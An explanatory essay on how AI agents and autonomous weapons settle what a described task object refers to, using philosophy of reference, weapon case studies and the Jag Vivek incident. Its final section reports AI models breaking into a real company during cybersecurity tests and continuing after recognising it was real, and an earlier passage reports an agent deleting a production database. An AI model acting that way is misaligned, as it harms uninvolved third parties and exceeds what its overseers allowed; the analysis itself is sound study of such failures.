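# AI agents that settle what their task refers to only while carrying it out

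## What it means to give an agent a description instead of a named object

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself, such as running commands on a company's servers or flying over a battlefield in search of radar. The person or body that gives the agent its task is its principal. Most tasks have an object, something to delete, copy, pay or attack. The principal can either name the object or describe it and leave the agent to find what fits.

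Take a company that rents storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which calls its virtual disks volumes. An engineer there can tell an agent "delete volume vol-1234567890abcdef0". Or she can tell it "delete the old staging volume". (Staging is the copy of a system on which a team rehearses changes before making them on the live one, known as production.)

The first instruction leaves the agent little to do. The reference page for AWS's deletion command, *DeleteVolume*, lists two inputs, a required volume ID and an optional switch for a trial run. The agent copies the ID from the instruction into the command and sends it. AWS deletes the volume if it isn't attached to a machine.

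The second instruction ends in the same command, which has no field for a description, so the agent must first use a list of volumes to turn the words into an ID. According to AWS's *DescribeVolumes*, a request for the list returns all of the customer's volumes unless the caller specifies some by ID. The caller can filter them by creation time, size, status, the snapshot (saved copy) they came from, or tags, which are labels attached to a volume. No filter corresponds to "old". The agent may take it to mean the earliest creation time, but a volume restored last week from a two-year-old snapshot has a creation time of last week. The agent can filter for "staging" only if someone at the company added that tag. Once the agent chooses a volume and copies its ID into the command, the two cases are indistinguishable. AWS checks that the caller has permission and that the volume is unattached, and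 the trial run checks only permission, so neither confirms that this is the volume the engineer meant.

Mistakes about what a description refers to can do serious damage. In 2026, according to the founder of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, an agent working on a routine staging task deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*).

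### Early and late binding

Binding is the step that fixes one particular thing, called the referent, as the object of the task. In early binding the principal fixes the referent before the agent starts, while in late binding the agent fixes it during the task.

The terms "early binding" and "late binding" come from programming, where "late binding" was in use by the 1960s. Programs refer to things by name, and each name has to be connected to a thing. Saltzer (1978), in *Naming and Binding of Objects*, defined binding a name as choosing a mapping from that name to a particular object. He added that a name refers to an object only within a context, which is a particular set of such mappings. In early binding, as Microsoft's *Early (vtable) and Late (IDispatch) Binding* describes it, the compiler, which translates the program before it runs, can already identify the object and resolves the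 reference at that point. In late binding, as Microsoft's *Using early binding and late binding in Automation* defines it, one program calls on another at run time, and the exact object need not be known at design time.

Even in ordinary software, late binding delays the discovery of some errors. In Microsoft's example, a program that calls a nonexistent Excel method, "TheImpossibleMethod", compiles normally and fails only when someone runs it. Programmers have accepted this drawback, some gladly. Alan Kay, one of the creators of the Smalltalk language, counted "extreme late-binding of all things" among the essentials of object-oriented programming in Kay (2003), an email on what the term meant.

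An agent told to use "the old staging volume" has to judge which volume is meant, because no fixed rule links the description to an object, so it may choose different volumes on different runs. A program looks up a name by a fixed rule. The same name in the same context therefore yields the same object, but it may still be the wrong one. Saltzer describes a system for the IBM 709 computer that searched a shared library whenever a programmer had forgotten to supply a piece of the program. Sometimes the library held an unrelated piece with the same name, and the system loaded it, "typically with disastrous results".

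Using a name in an instruction doesn't guarantee early binding, which depends on who fixes the referent and when, not on the instruction's grammar. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running packaged applications, lets an operator specify a package (an "image") by digest or by tag. A digest is a code computed from the image's content, so it always identifies the same image. A tag such as "latest" looks like a name but works like a description, because it can be moved between images and refers to whichever one carries it at the time of lookup. Kubernetes' *Images* advises against using "latest" in production, partly because it makes it harder for operators to track which version is running.

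### From description to act

Late binding breaks down into five steps, and different people control different ones.

| Step | With "the old staging volume" | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Description: the words or criteria for what to act on | The engineer types the phrase | The principal |
| Candidate set: everything the agent could reach and might take to fit | Every volume the agent's login can delete and that might pass for the old staging one | Mostly whoever grants the agent its access |
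| Matching: comparing candidates with the description | The agent reads tags, dates and attachments | The agent, relying on labels that other people wrote |
| Binding: fixing on one candidate | The agent picks an ID | The agent, unless a person must confirm |
| Act | The agent sends the deletion command | The agent, though AWS can refuse |

In early binding, the principal has completed the first four steps before the agent starts. In late binding, the description may be the only step she fully controls. An administrator who never sees the instruction may have set the agent's access months before, and a colleague who has since left may have added the tags.

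The candidate set limits the damage that poor matching can do. An agent that can reach only staging volumes might delete the wrong one, but it can't delete a production volume. An agent with access to everything can, even if its judgment is better. An agent also may not have looked at every volume it can reach. AWS recommends fetching long lists a page at a time, and an agent that stops after the first page compares fewer volumes than it can delete. The order of the list may also vary, so choosing the first volume that fits may select a different one from one run to the next.

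A search-and-attack weapon follows the same steps, but it works from sensor readings instead of a list and compares them with a stored pattern called the target profile.

### A certain sloop, or any sloop

Philosophers had a distinction for this long before anyone had agents to instruct. Quine, in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), observed that "I want a sloop" has two readings. On the first, there is a certain sloop that the speaker wants. With ∃x for "there is an x such that":

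∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I want x)

On the second reading the speaker seeks "mere relief from slooplessness", and any sloop will do. Now the "there is" falls inside the wish:

I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

Quine called the first sense relational and the second notional. Philosophers now usually call them *de re* (about the thing) and *de dicto* (about what is said). In another of his examples, Ernest, a sportsman in Africa, may be hunting for any lion or for a particular one, such as a stray from a circus. Similarly, Witold, who wishes for a president, may have a candidate in mind or may only want the country to have that form of government. Spanish can mark the difference in the verb: *un perro que habla* means a particular dog that talks, while *un perro que hable* means any dog that talks. English leaves it to context. Quine attributed the ambiguity to two senses of verbs like "want"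 and "believe". Cohen (2008), in teaching notes on the paper, remarks that the formulas make it look like a difference only in where "there is" appears.

Our engineer's instruction is ambiguous in the same way. She could use the same words to mean one particular volume, or to mean that any volume fitting the phrase can be deleted because she wants a smaller storage bill.

Quine also found a complication that applies to agents. Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes the man is a spy. Ralph also vaguely knows a gray-haired pillar of the community, whom he once saw at the beach, and would deny that this man is a spy. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. To settle whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy, Quine separated two kinds of belief report. The first relates Ralph to a whole sentence, and replacing one description of Ortcutt with another can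 make a true report false, which Quine called being "referentially opaque". The second relates Ralph to the attribute of being a spy and to Ortcutt himself, and it holds however one describes Ortcutt. In this second sense, Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he is not, but Quine did not accuse Ralph of contradicting himself. He argued that the same treatment applies to wishing and striving.

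Principals can easily end up in Ralph's position. Suppose the engineer has also told the agent never to touch the volume with the customer invoices, and somebody has since moved the invoices onto the old staging volume. Both instructions are sensible and she is clear about what she wants, but she doesn't know that the two descriptions now refer to the same volume. If the agent correctly identifies the staging volume and deletes it, it does something she expressly ruled out under the other description.

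### Whatever fits, or the thing in mind

Quine's distinction concerns what a person wants, and Keith Donnellan drew a related one about how a speaker uses a phrase. Donnellan's distinction gives a test for when an agent has identified the right object. In his *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), someone finds Smith horribly murdered and exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane." The speaker doesn't know who did it and means whoever did. Donnellan called this the attributive use. Later, Jones stands trial for the murder and behaves oddly in the dock, and an onlooker says the same sentence, meaning Jones. This is the referential use, in which the description serves only to pick somebody out and could be replaced by another that picks out the same person.

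Donnellan distinguished two uses of "Smith's murderer is insane" by supposing that Smith killed himself, so that nobody fits the description. A speaker who meant whoever murdered Smith has then called nobody insane. A speaker who meant Jones in particular has still said something about Jones, and Jones could reasonably object to it. Donnellan's other example is a party guest who sees a man across the room and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The question can be answered even if the man's glass holds water. The chairman of the Teetotalers Union might ask the same question after hearing that somebody is drinking a martini at the union's annual party. If the report is false, his question has no answer.

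Donnellan extended the point to orders, where it applies directly to agents. Someone says, "Bring me the book on the table." If the speaker has a certain book in mind and it is lying beside the table, a helper can bring it and ask whether it is the one the speaker meant. But if the speaker has just heard that someone left a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should be put, then only a book on that table will do. If there is none, nobody can obey the order.

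The two uses therefore set different standards for a wrong-object error, in which the agent acts on something other than what the principal meant. If the engineer has a particular volume in mind, that volume is the right one even if its tag reads "test", and an agent that deletes a different volume tagged "staging" makes this error even though it followed her words. If she means whatever fits the description, the description is the only standard, and if nothing fits, the agent should delete nothing and report back. Donnellan's helper can bring the book and ask afterwards, but any question about a deletion has to come before it.

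The wording of a description does not determine which way it is being used. Donnellan held that this depends on the speaker's intentions on the occasion, and that even the speaker's beliefs do not decide it. A person convinced of Jones's guilt can still say "Smith's murderer" and mean whoever murdered Smith. A visitor who believes a usurper is not the king can still ask the man's attendants whether "the king" is in, and succeed in asking about him. Engineers do something similar when they keep calling a volume "staging" long after the staging system has moved elsewhere. Saul Kripke and others later disputed whether Donnellan's distinction belongs to the meaning of the words or only to what speakers do with them. On either view, the agent faces the same difficulty, because it has the words and must infer the intention.

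### Unclear is not the same as unsettled

Late binding can happen even when a task is worded precisely. Take "the cheapest flight to Lisbon at noon tomorrow", meaning the one with the lowest listed fare at that hour. Unless there is a tie, everyone who looks at the fares at noon will pick the same flight, but nobody can say today which flight that is. In a similar example from Donnellan, someone in 1960 predicts that "the Republican candidate for president in 1964" will be a conservative. The phrase turned out to fit Barry Goldwater, but the speaker, who had no idea who the nominee would be, had not been talking about him.

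"The old one" is the reverse case. The agent can inspect all four volumes on the screen, but looking further may not settle which one is meant, because the phrase gives no rule for choosing among them.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this second situation into a benchmark for software agents. It has 69 families of maintenance tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behavior of a real tool. The instructions identify their object at four levels of clarity. The first level gives a full and unique name, while the higher levels use phrases like "the old one" or "the stale config", which match several candidates. The files, tools and correct answer stay the same across levels. Because the right object is there in every run, the benchmark is a good test of unclear wording, but it is less informative about objects that nobody could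 yet have named.

The remedies differ too. The agent can clear up "the old one" at once by asking the principal. Saltzer thought ambiguity in the names people use was often acceptable because the system can ask the person who typed the name. He had in mind someone sitting at a terminal, though, and an agent that works through the night may have nobody to ask. Asking about tomorrow's flight doesn't help, because the principal does not know either. But she can settle today the rule for choosing the flight, including what to do about a tie.

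Some instructions have both problems. "Delete any old-looking volume that turns up next month" is unclear, and its object may not exist yet.

### Why principals leave the choice to the agent

People assigning a task often have no alternative to describing its object. They may not know which object it is, as when the task is to find and stop whichever process is slowing down a server. The object may move, like a truck-mounted radar, the standard military case, so that a position fixed in the morning is useless by the afternoon. Or it may not exist yet. An instruction to delete each night's temporary files a week after they appear covers files that no one has created, so nobody could write it as a list of names.

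Late binding also lets one instruction serve many cases. Microsoft says it is sometimes necessary, for instance when a single function has to act on any of several objects. Saltzer made a related argument for letting a name mean different things to different users, so that two people can run the same text editor on their own documents without anyone rewriting the program for each of them.

None of this applies to the old staging volume, which already exists and stays where it is. The engineer could open the list and copy the ID herself. She leaves that to the agent because it saves a few minutes, or because she no longer remembers which volume it is. If she looked, she might notice that the volume with the right tag was twice the size she expected, or that someone had attached it to a machine that morning.

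## How search-and-attack weapons pick a target

A weapon that searches for its own target carries a radar, a radio receiver or a camera, and it picks the target from whatever that sensor detects in the area it covers.

Richard Moyes set out a simple model of these weapons in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organization that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, a machine analyzes the data, and if the analysis meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place. The sequence runs without a person, inside what Moyes calls an envelope of time and space.

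Moyes contrasts this with older ways of attacking. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when". It believes that a tank is at a certain spot and fires there. The shell needs no model of a tank, and it does not check whether the crew was right about what is there. The other kind of weapon applies force to a "what". Its commander specifies a kind of thing, and the weapon determines the place and time from its sensor data. Landmines, naval mines, some guided missiles and missile-defense systems all do this, so the category is much older than modern AI.

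A search-and-attack weapon picks a target using a target profile, the set of conditions under which it applies force. For many landmines the profile is a weight, for some torpedoes a sound, and for some anti-armor weapons a shape in the heat image. The profile serves the same purpose as the words "old staging volume" did for the software agent, but it can contain only what the sensor measures, and no sensor measures whether something is an enemy.

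In the crudest case, a common type of anti-personnel mine explodes when something presses on it with more than about 10 kg. Its makers meant it for soldiers, but a child or a goat also fits the profile. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kg has a narrower profile because fewer things are that heavy, but both army trucks and farm tractors fit it. Moyes therefore separates the profile from the "intended target set", the things that people want the weapon to hit. Some intended targets may also not fit the profile.

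### Harpoon: an expected position and a radar

The Harpoon is an American anti-ship missile, in service since 1977 according to the U.S. Navy's fact file. A crew launches it at a ship that may be well over the horizon.

The crew determines where the target ship is, then launches the Harpoon missile, which flies toward that location low over the water. *Boeing (McDonnell Douglas) AGM/RGM/UGM-84 Harpoon*, a reference page on the missile's versions, describes its navigation unit as less accurate than a full inertial system but good enough for the missile's range, about 140 km from a surface launcher. The missile's own radar, called the seeker, turns on at a preset distance from the expected position. The seeker has four search patterns, according to the Navy's air training command, CNATRA. Once it has located a ship, the missile homes on that ship. *Harpoon Antiship Cruise*, a Navy training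 text, says the missile can also home passively, without sending out radar pulses, when the enemy is using electronic countermeasures. A contact fuse sets off the 500-pound warhead.

Ships move while the missile is in the air, so the crew can't just aim at a point. The missile has to find the target again when it arrives, and the binding happens then. The crew has a certain ship in mind, as Quine's speaker might want a certain sloop, but the information the missile carries is mostly that ship's expected position. If another ship is nearer to that position, or easier for the radar to find, the missile may home on it without malfunctioning.

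### Harpy: any radar in the library

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, an explosive drone that circles an area until it finds a target. It attacks radars by homing in on their signals. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026).

The Harpy's operators can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is, or whether there is one. It circles the area searching for radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of signatures from hostile air-defense systems. It dives at the source if it confirms a match, and aborts if the radar stops emitting.

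People decide beforehand that they may attack active hostile radars, assemble the library, set how confident a match must be, and choose the area. The weapon then collects the signals, assesses the match and settles on one emitter, which nobody had specifically in mind. The description is attributive in Donnellan's sense, so if nothing fits it, there is nothing to attack.

With the Harpoon, the typical wrong-object error is hitting a ship other than the one the crew chose. The Harpy can't make that error, because its crew chose no particular radar. It can still attack the wrong object if its library doesn't reliably distinguish hostile radars from other transmitters. A signature identifies a type of transmitter, not who operates it. If two armies or a neutral neighbor own the same model, the signals may look alike, and a decoy only has to send a matching signal. The abort rule prevents a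 different error, which is diving at a radar's last known position after it falls silent. The Harpy has then lost its only evidence of the target, so it abandons the attack.

### SPICE-250: learned appearances

The SPICE-250 is a guided glide bomb from another Israeli company, Rafael. In the Lieber Institute post, Sari describes its automatic target recognition mode. Before the strike, the system learns the characteristics of different target types. During the strike, it compares its camera images with those learned representations. A user-defined policy determines whether it may go on to a secondary target.

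Sari thinks that the division of labor is the same as with the Harpy but that the machine's share is larger. One reason is that the bomb classifies objects by proxy features. A camera can register the outline of a launcher on a truck bed but not that the truck belongs to an army, so the outline has to stand in for that fact. The other reason is that the weapon must keep track of the object during the time between detecting it and striking it.

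A target profile is also harder to check in advance when the weapon uses a recognizer trained on images instead of a library of radar signatures. An officer can go through the library and ask why a particular system is in it, but a trained recognizer usually has no such list. The officer can examine its training images and test results, yet may not find out which features it relies on until it encounters something unfamiliar that shares them.

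| Weapon | What people fix before launch | What the weapon fixes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harpoon | A particular ship's expected position, and how far from it the radar comes on | Which ship it homes on |
| Harpy | The search area, the library of signatures and the confidence a match needs | Which emitter it dives on, if any |
| SPICE-250, in recognition mode | The types of target, the confidence a match needs and the policy on secondary targets | Which object in view counts as one of those types |

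### What a match threshold does

Sensor data rarely matches a stored pattern exactly. A radar signal arrives weak or mixed with others, and a launcher seen from behind looks little like one seen from the side. The analysis therefore scores how closely the data matches the pattern. The match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match.

With a high threshold, the weapon attacks fewer objects that only resemble a target, but it also misses more of the real targets that its sensor detects poorly. A low threshold has the opposite effect. Moving the threshold adds no information, so it can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a better sensor or a better target profile.

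Moyes makes a similar point about whole profiles. A very narrow profile has few uses and may miss intended targets whose sensor data doesn't match it closely enough. A cruder one is more likely to include other things, so its users may have to control more strictly where the weapon operates. The example in the Article 36 paper is a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander who wants to hit enemy armor could cause significant civilian harm with it in an area where civilian and military vehicles mix. Where the only engines belong to the enemy, the same weapon, with the same settings and the same error rate per object, might do exactly what the commander wants.

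### Why a good matcher can be wrong half the time

Suppose a search area holds 2 real targets and 200 other objects. The weapon recognizes each real target with probability 0.9 and mistakes each other object for a target with probability 0.01. These rates make it sound like a good recognizer.

The expected number of correct matches is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The expected number of wrong ones is 200 × 0.01 = 2.0. Of 3.8 expected matches, then, 2.0 are wrong, or about 53%. In general, with T targets, each matched with probability p, and N other objects, each matched with probability q:

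share of matches that are wrong = Nq / (Tp + Nq)

The result surprises people because they mistake 0.9, the chance that a target produces a match, for the chance that a match is a target. The commander needs the second probability, which also depends on how many other things are out there. Statisticians call neglecting that number the base-rate fallacy.

The table changes one thing at a time. All the figures are invented, including the match rates for the stricter and looser thresholds.

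| Case | Right matches expected | Wrong matches expected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.8 | 2.0 | 53% |
| Half the area: both targets still inside, 100 other objects | 1.8 | 1.0 | 36% |
| Twice the area: no more targets, 400 other objects | 1.8 | 4.0 | 69% |
| Same area, nearly empty: 20 other objects | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Same area, crowded: 2,000 other objects | 1.8 | 20 | 92% |
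| Stricter threshold: p = 0.7, q = 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 13% |
| Looser threshold: p = 0.98, q = 0.05 | 1.96 | 10 | 84% |
| Both targets have left, 200 other objects | 0 | 2.0 | 100% |

A larger area raises the share only if it brings in more clutter without more targets. If it also brought in targets at the same density, giving 4 targets and 400 other objects, the share would stay at 53%, but the expected number of wrong matches would still double to 4.0. A longer search can have the same effect as a larger area, because more vehicles will pass under a weapon that circles over a road for six hours than under one that circles for ten minutes.

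The last row matters most for a weapon like the Harpy, which operators can launch without knowing whether any targets are present. If the targets have gone, every match is a mistake, however well the weapon distinguishes targets from other objects.

In the table, the stricter threshold cuts false matches tenfold while losing less than a quarter of the true ones. Whether a real weapon would do as well depends on what the 200 other objects are, because the figure of 0.01 is an average. Each object might have the same small chance of fooling the sensor on a bad look, or 198 might never match while 2 look so much like the target that they always do. Both cases give 2.0 wrong matches. A stricter threshold helps in the first case but does almost nothing in the second, because the lookalikes score as high as the targets.

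A weapon with one warhead may match several objects but can attack only once. If it meets the objects in random order, attacks the first match and makes its errors independently, the chance that it hits a wrong object is about 46% in the starting case. That is a little below 53% because an area that produces five false matches still receives only one attack.

### The Jag Vivek

In December 1988, a U.S. Navy F/A-18 Hornet from the aircraft carrier Constellation fired a practice Harpoon missile, with no explosive, at a disused ship serving as a target in the Pacific Missile Range off Hawaii. The missile instead hit a lookalike, the Jag Vivek, an Indian merchant ship on its way to Singapore. It tore into the superstructure near the radio room and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

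The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says*. The Navy said that the freighter had entered restricted waters and caused the missile to be "diverted". In a written statement, the Navy conceded that the aircraft had launched the missile so near the freighter's course that it homed on the freighter instead of the hulk. A spokesman, Petty Officer Paul Floyd, said that the Navy had given notice four days earlier that the range would be in use, and that it broadcast warnings over marine radio at certain times of day. He said that a thorough search of the area for ships and aircraft was standard practice before firing. He found it "difficult to believe" that nobody had done one, but said the inquiry would have to find out.

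The captain, P.M. Mirchandani, gave the Associated Press a different account. He said that he had followed a course the missile range gave him, and that forty minutes before the missile struck, the range told him he was clear of the area. Navy officials could not confirm this, according to an item in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

Both accounts can be true, since the people running the range could have sent the ship into restricted waters. If Mirchandani was right, someone in the Navy knew about the freighter well before the launch, and either the advice that it was clear was wrong or the danger area reached further than the adviser thought. At an assumed 15 knots, a freighter covers ten nautical miles in forty minutes, so by the time of the impact the ship could have been far from where the captain received that advice.

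The pilot could not have noticed, since the launch, according to Floyd, took place beyond visual range of both ships. Floyd gave the missile's nominal range as 65 miles and its speed as 684 miles an hour. At full range, it would fly for nearly six minutes, long enough for a ship at 20 knots to move about two miles.

According to the Navy's statement, as the Deseret News printed it, the missile's seeker guided on the merchant ship, which is how a Harpoon finds any ship. "Diverted" is therefore an odd word for what happened, because it suggests that something pulled the missile off a fixed line. The Navy had chosen the hulk as the target, but the missile's seeker determined which of the two ships it hit. Raising a match threshold would have helped only if the seeker could tell a working freighter from a disused hulk. If it couldn't, the protection was to keep every other ship out of the area,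 and the Navy failed to do that.

Press reports disagree on several details:

- The main Los Angeles Times story gave the freighter's length as 550 feet. The Deseret News gave 250 feet, and so did another item in *The Nation*.
- The Los Angeles Times put the ship about 80 miles northwest of Kauai, and the Deseret News 200 miles northwest of Honolulu. These are roughly the same place, since Kauai is itself about 100 miles northwest of Honolulu.
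- The Deseret News called the missile supersonic. The speed that Floyd gave is below the speed of sound.
- The newspapers dated the accident to Monday, which was December 12. The Comms Museum's *Chronology of Naval Accidents 1945 to 1988*, adapted from an earlier American compilation, has December 11.
- The Indian embassy spoke of several injuries besides the death, which the Los Angeles Times could not confirm.

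Only the discrepancy in the ship's length bears on the cause. A larger ship generally returns a stronger radar echo, so a 550-foot freighter might have stood out more than a 250-foot one. Neither newspaper gave the hulk's size.

The outcome of the Navy's inquiry does not appear to be public. The U.S. Navy's *JAG Manual Investigations* is an archived list of investigation records released under the Freedom of Information Act. It includes the fire on the submarine Bonefish in April 1988 and the 1992 case in which the carrier Saratoga fired missiles at a Turkish ship, but not the Jag Vivek. A report may still exist, because the list covers only records that people have requested or seem likely to request. The museum's chronology says the accident happened because the missile "confused" the hulk with the merchant ship, but cites no finding. It is still unclear whether anyone searched the area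 before the launch, and whether the range told the captain that he was clear.

### What is known about current weapons

The best-documented weapons that choose their own targets are defensive guns. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the U.S. Navy introduced in 1980 and that more than twenty other countries have since adopted. It searches for targets, detects them, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target, with no operator input during the engagement. According to Sari, armed forces have so far used automated weapons like this mainly against targets such as incoming missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. These cases fall in the low-clutter rows of the table. Sari expects better sensors and machine learning to extend such targeting to more kinds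 of targets and places.

There is good evidence about how the Harpy and the SPICE-250 are designed, but little about how they have been used. In August 2026 Sari called both "fielded", meaning that armed forces have them. The Lieber Institute post cites no particular attack by either weapon in 2025 or 2026 and gives no error rate. Sari's longer paper uses "configurations modelled on real systems", so it is a lawyer's analysis of who does what, not a record of tests or combat.

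Developers and military buyers publish more confident claims. *Harpoon*, a page by NAVAIR, the U.S. Navy command that buys the missile, describes its "high survivability and effectiveness" but gives no figure for how often it hits the wrong ship. Reports of trials are more informative, though they are usually written by the organizations that ran the trials.

One such trial, of an Indian anti-ship missile, bears directly on the Jag Vivek problem. The Northeast Herald's *DRDO, Indian Navy successfully conduct flight trials of naval anti-ship missile* reports that the operators launched the missile on a bearing toward several targets close together, and that it locked on after launch. It first selected a large target within a specified search zone. In the final phase, the pilot switched it to a smaller, hidden target, which it hit "with pinpoint accuracy". This appears to be the trial that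 the defense magazine SP's Naval Forces reported on February 26, 2025. If the report is accurate, the missile can pick a ship for itself and the pilot can overrule that choice in flight. The report doesn't show how often the missile's first choice is right, and in this trial the pilot wanted a different target. SP's Naval Forces' *DRDO & Indian Navy successfully conduct maiden salvo launch* (2026) reports a first salvo launch in April 2026, but firing several missiles together is not in itself evidence that they choose their own targets.

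Many weapons that look autonomous only follow a target that a person has marked. For example, a drone pilot may put a box around a vehicle on the screen, after which the software steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. The software has to keep track of the vehicle, which can be hard, but the pilot chose it. Footage of the impact would look much the same if the software had found the vehicle by itself, so an investigator needs a log or the crew's testimony to establish whether a person had already chosen that vehicle when the weapon locked on.

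The U.S. Defense Department's 2023 directive, which Sari quotes, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because this definition depends on intent, the Harpoon that killed a man on the Jag Vivek would seem to meet it, since the Navy had selected the hulk and meant the missile to hit nothing else.

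## How software agents pick the file, account or system to act on

A software agent works from text and sometimes from screenshots. It has information about a file or an account only if that item appears in a list, a search result or a screenshot.

### From the words to the command

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the harness. As Ji and colleagues describe it, the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a request to an outside service, then the harness runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the task ends. Because the model only produces text, the harness carries out the actions, using whatever login it has.

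Suppose an office manager tells an agent, "Delete the duplicate of the March customer list." The harness gives the model her sentence along with some text she may never see, such as a description of the tools, a set of standing rules and the name of the current folder. The model proposes a command to list the files in that folder, and the harness returns three names:

- customers_march.csv
- customers_march (1).csv
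- customers_april.csv

Browsers often add "(1)" when someone downloads the same file twice, so the model assumes the second file is the duplicate and proposes a command to delete it. The command contains the file's name but nothing about duplicates. Like AWS with the staging volume, the operating system can check whether the agent has permission to delete the file, but not whether it is the right file.

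Suppose the manager spent an hour last week correcting phone numbers in the "(1)" file because she happened to open that one. The agent could have discovered the changes by comparing the two March files. Since the files differed, neither was strictly a duplicate, and the agent should have asked her which one to keep. Ji and colleagues examined logs of agents given unclear instructions and found that the agents tended to infer a plausible object from the local context and act on it without asking.

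Many harnesses can ask the user to approve each command before running it. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that users of its coding agent approve 93% of such requests. The manager would probably have approved this one, since people also take "(1)" to mean a duplicate.

### What the agent sees and what it can change

The manager didn't mention a folder, but the current folder determined which files the agent compared. As Saltzer pointed out, a name refers to an object only within a context. An agent takes much of that context from settings that the instruction doesn't mention.

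A command to delete the folder "build" deletes whichever "build" is inside the current folder. If the agent has just tried to change folders and didn't notice that the attempt failed, the command runs in the old folder and may delete the wrong "build". The logged-in account can also determine whom a name refers to. An agent told to forward the lease to Anna may find a colleague if the browser is logged in to the user's work email, and an aunt if it is logged in to the personal one.

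Environment settings, which are values that someone stores in advance for programs to read, are harder to notice. A developer often keeps a database's address in one of them so that the reset command doesn't need to include it. Suppose she pointed the setting at the live database yesterday to investigate a complaint and forgot to change it back. If she then tells an agent to reset the test database, it may choose the right command and still wipe the live database.

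Search ranking also narrows the choice. An agent looking for "the Henderson contract" on a shared drive may receive only the first ten results. If the drive lists recently edited files first, a draft edited this morning ranks above the signed contract, which was last edited two years ago. If the signed contract falls outside the first ten, the agent may choose the wrong file even after comparing the results carefully.

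What the agent can change depends mainly on its access token, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove it is authorized. The server accepts the token from whoever holds it, and the token's permissions may not match the task. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the options at Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. The broadest token covers everything in a customer's account. Others cover one workspace or one project, and a customer can restrict a project token to a single environment, such as staging. A fourth option, meant for outside applications, grants only the permissions that the user has approved.

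An agent given the same instruction can choose from very different sets of files, accounts or systems depending on which access token it holds. Ji and colleagues cite an access control model from NIST, the US standards institute, in which decisions depend on who is asking, what action they want to take, on which object and in what environment. If a server checks only who is asking, the agent has to get the action, object and environment right itself.

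### Turning "the second invoice" into a place on a page

Some services offer no commands for an agent to send, so the agent has to use their web pages as a person would. In one method, the harness extracts the page's structure, much as a browser does for a blind user's screen reader, and numbers everything the agent could click on. The model then outputs a number, such as "click 47". In the other, the model receives a screenshot and outputs the position to click, such as 612 pixels across and 388 down.

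To follow the instruction "pay the second invoice", the model has to work out which parts of the page are invoices, put them in order, choose the second, and find its button. If every row has a button labeled "Pay", only a button's place in the layout connects it to an invoice. The final click identifies the button by a number or a position and doesn't include the supplier or the amount.

An agent told to pay the second invoice in a list may choose the right invoice but click one row too low, or it may choose the wrong invoice. Researchers call the step from a description to a place on the screen grounding. They typically test it by giving a model a screenshot and a description that fits one element, then checking whether its click lands inside that element. A model could pass every such test and still choose the wrong invoice, because "second" can be ambiguous. The list may run from newest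 to oldest or the reverse, and the site may pin an overdue invoice to the top. The user may also have been looking at only unpaid invoices, while the agent's browser shows all of them.

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a hypothetical agent gets each click right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete a ten-click task without a wrong click in about 74% of runs. Many wrong clicks are harmless because they only open the wrong page and the agent can go back, but mistakenly clicking the final "Pay" button is harder to undo.

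### When two things share a name

Human-readable names are convenient, but two things can share one. Two teams may each have a database called "main". An agent that finds one of them may have no reason to look for the other, because the one it found fits the name.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious case of this kind. Anthropic was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. In each exercise, the model attacked a made-up company on a test network to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The partner that built one exercise had given the made-up company a name that was also a real company's web domain. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner.

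In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the made-up company. It then found the real one on the internet, mistook it for the target and broke in. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data.

The testers used the name to refer to a particular target, but it also matched the real company. The open connection had made that company a possible target without anyone knowing, and the prompt did not limit where the model could look for the hidden information. The model could not reach the intended target, so the real company was the only match available to it.

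The shared name explains why the model first attacked the wrong system, but not why it continued after it had good evidence of the error. In all four runs, the model eventually recognized that the system was real, but it never stopped the attack for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic judged this and two related incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it was calling the models' actions misaligned, but only in a narrow way, because the models only tried to solve their exercises. Anthropic had edited the transcript of one of the other incidents to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still attacked. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How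 AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic named two causes, "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task, and "biased reasoning", selective interpretation of the evidence in order to keep working. In reconstructions of the incidents, severely harmful actions fell from 82% to roughly 31–33% with two newer models.

Biased reasoning is a particular problem in late binding because the agent that judges whether an object fits is also trying to finish the task. If it rejects the only candidate it can reach, it has to stop.

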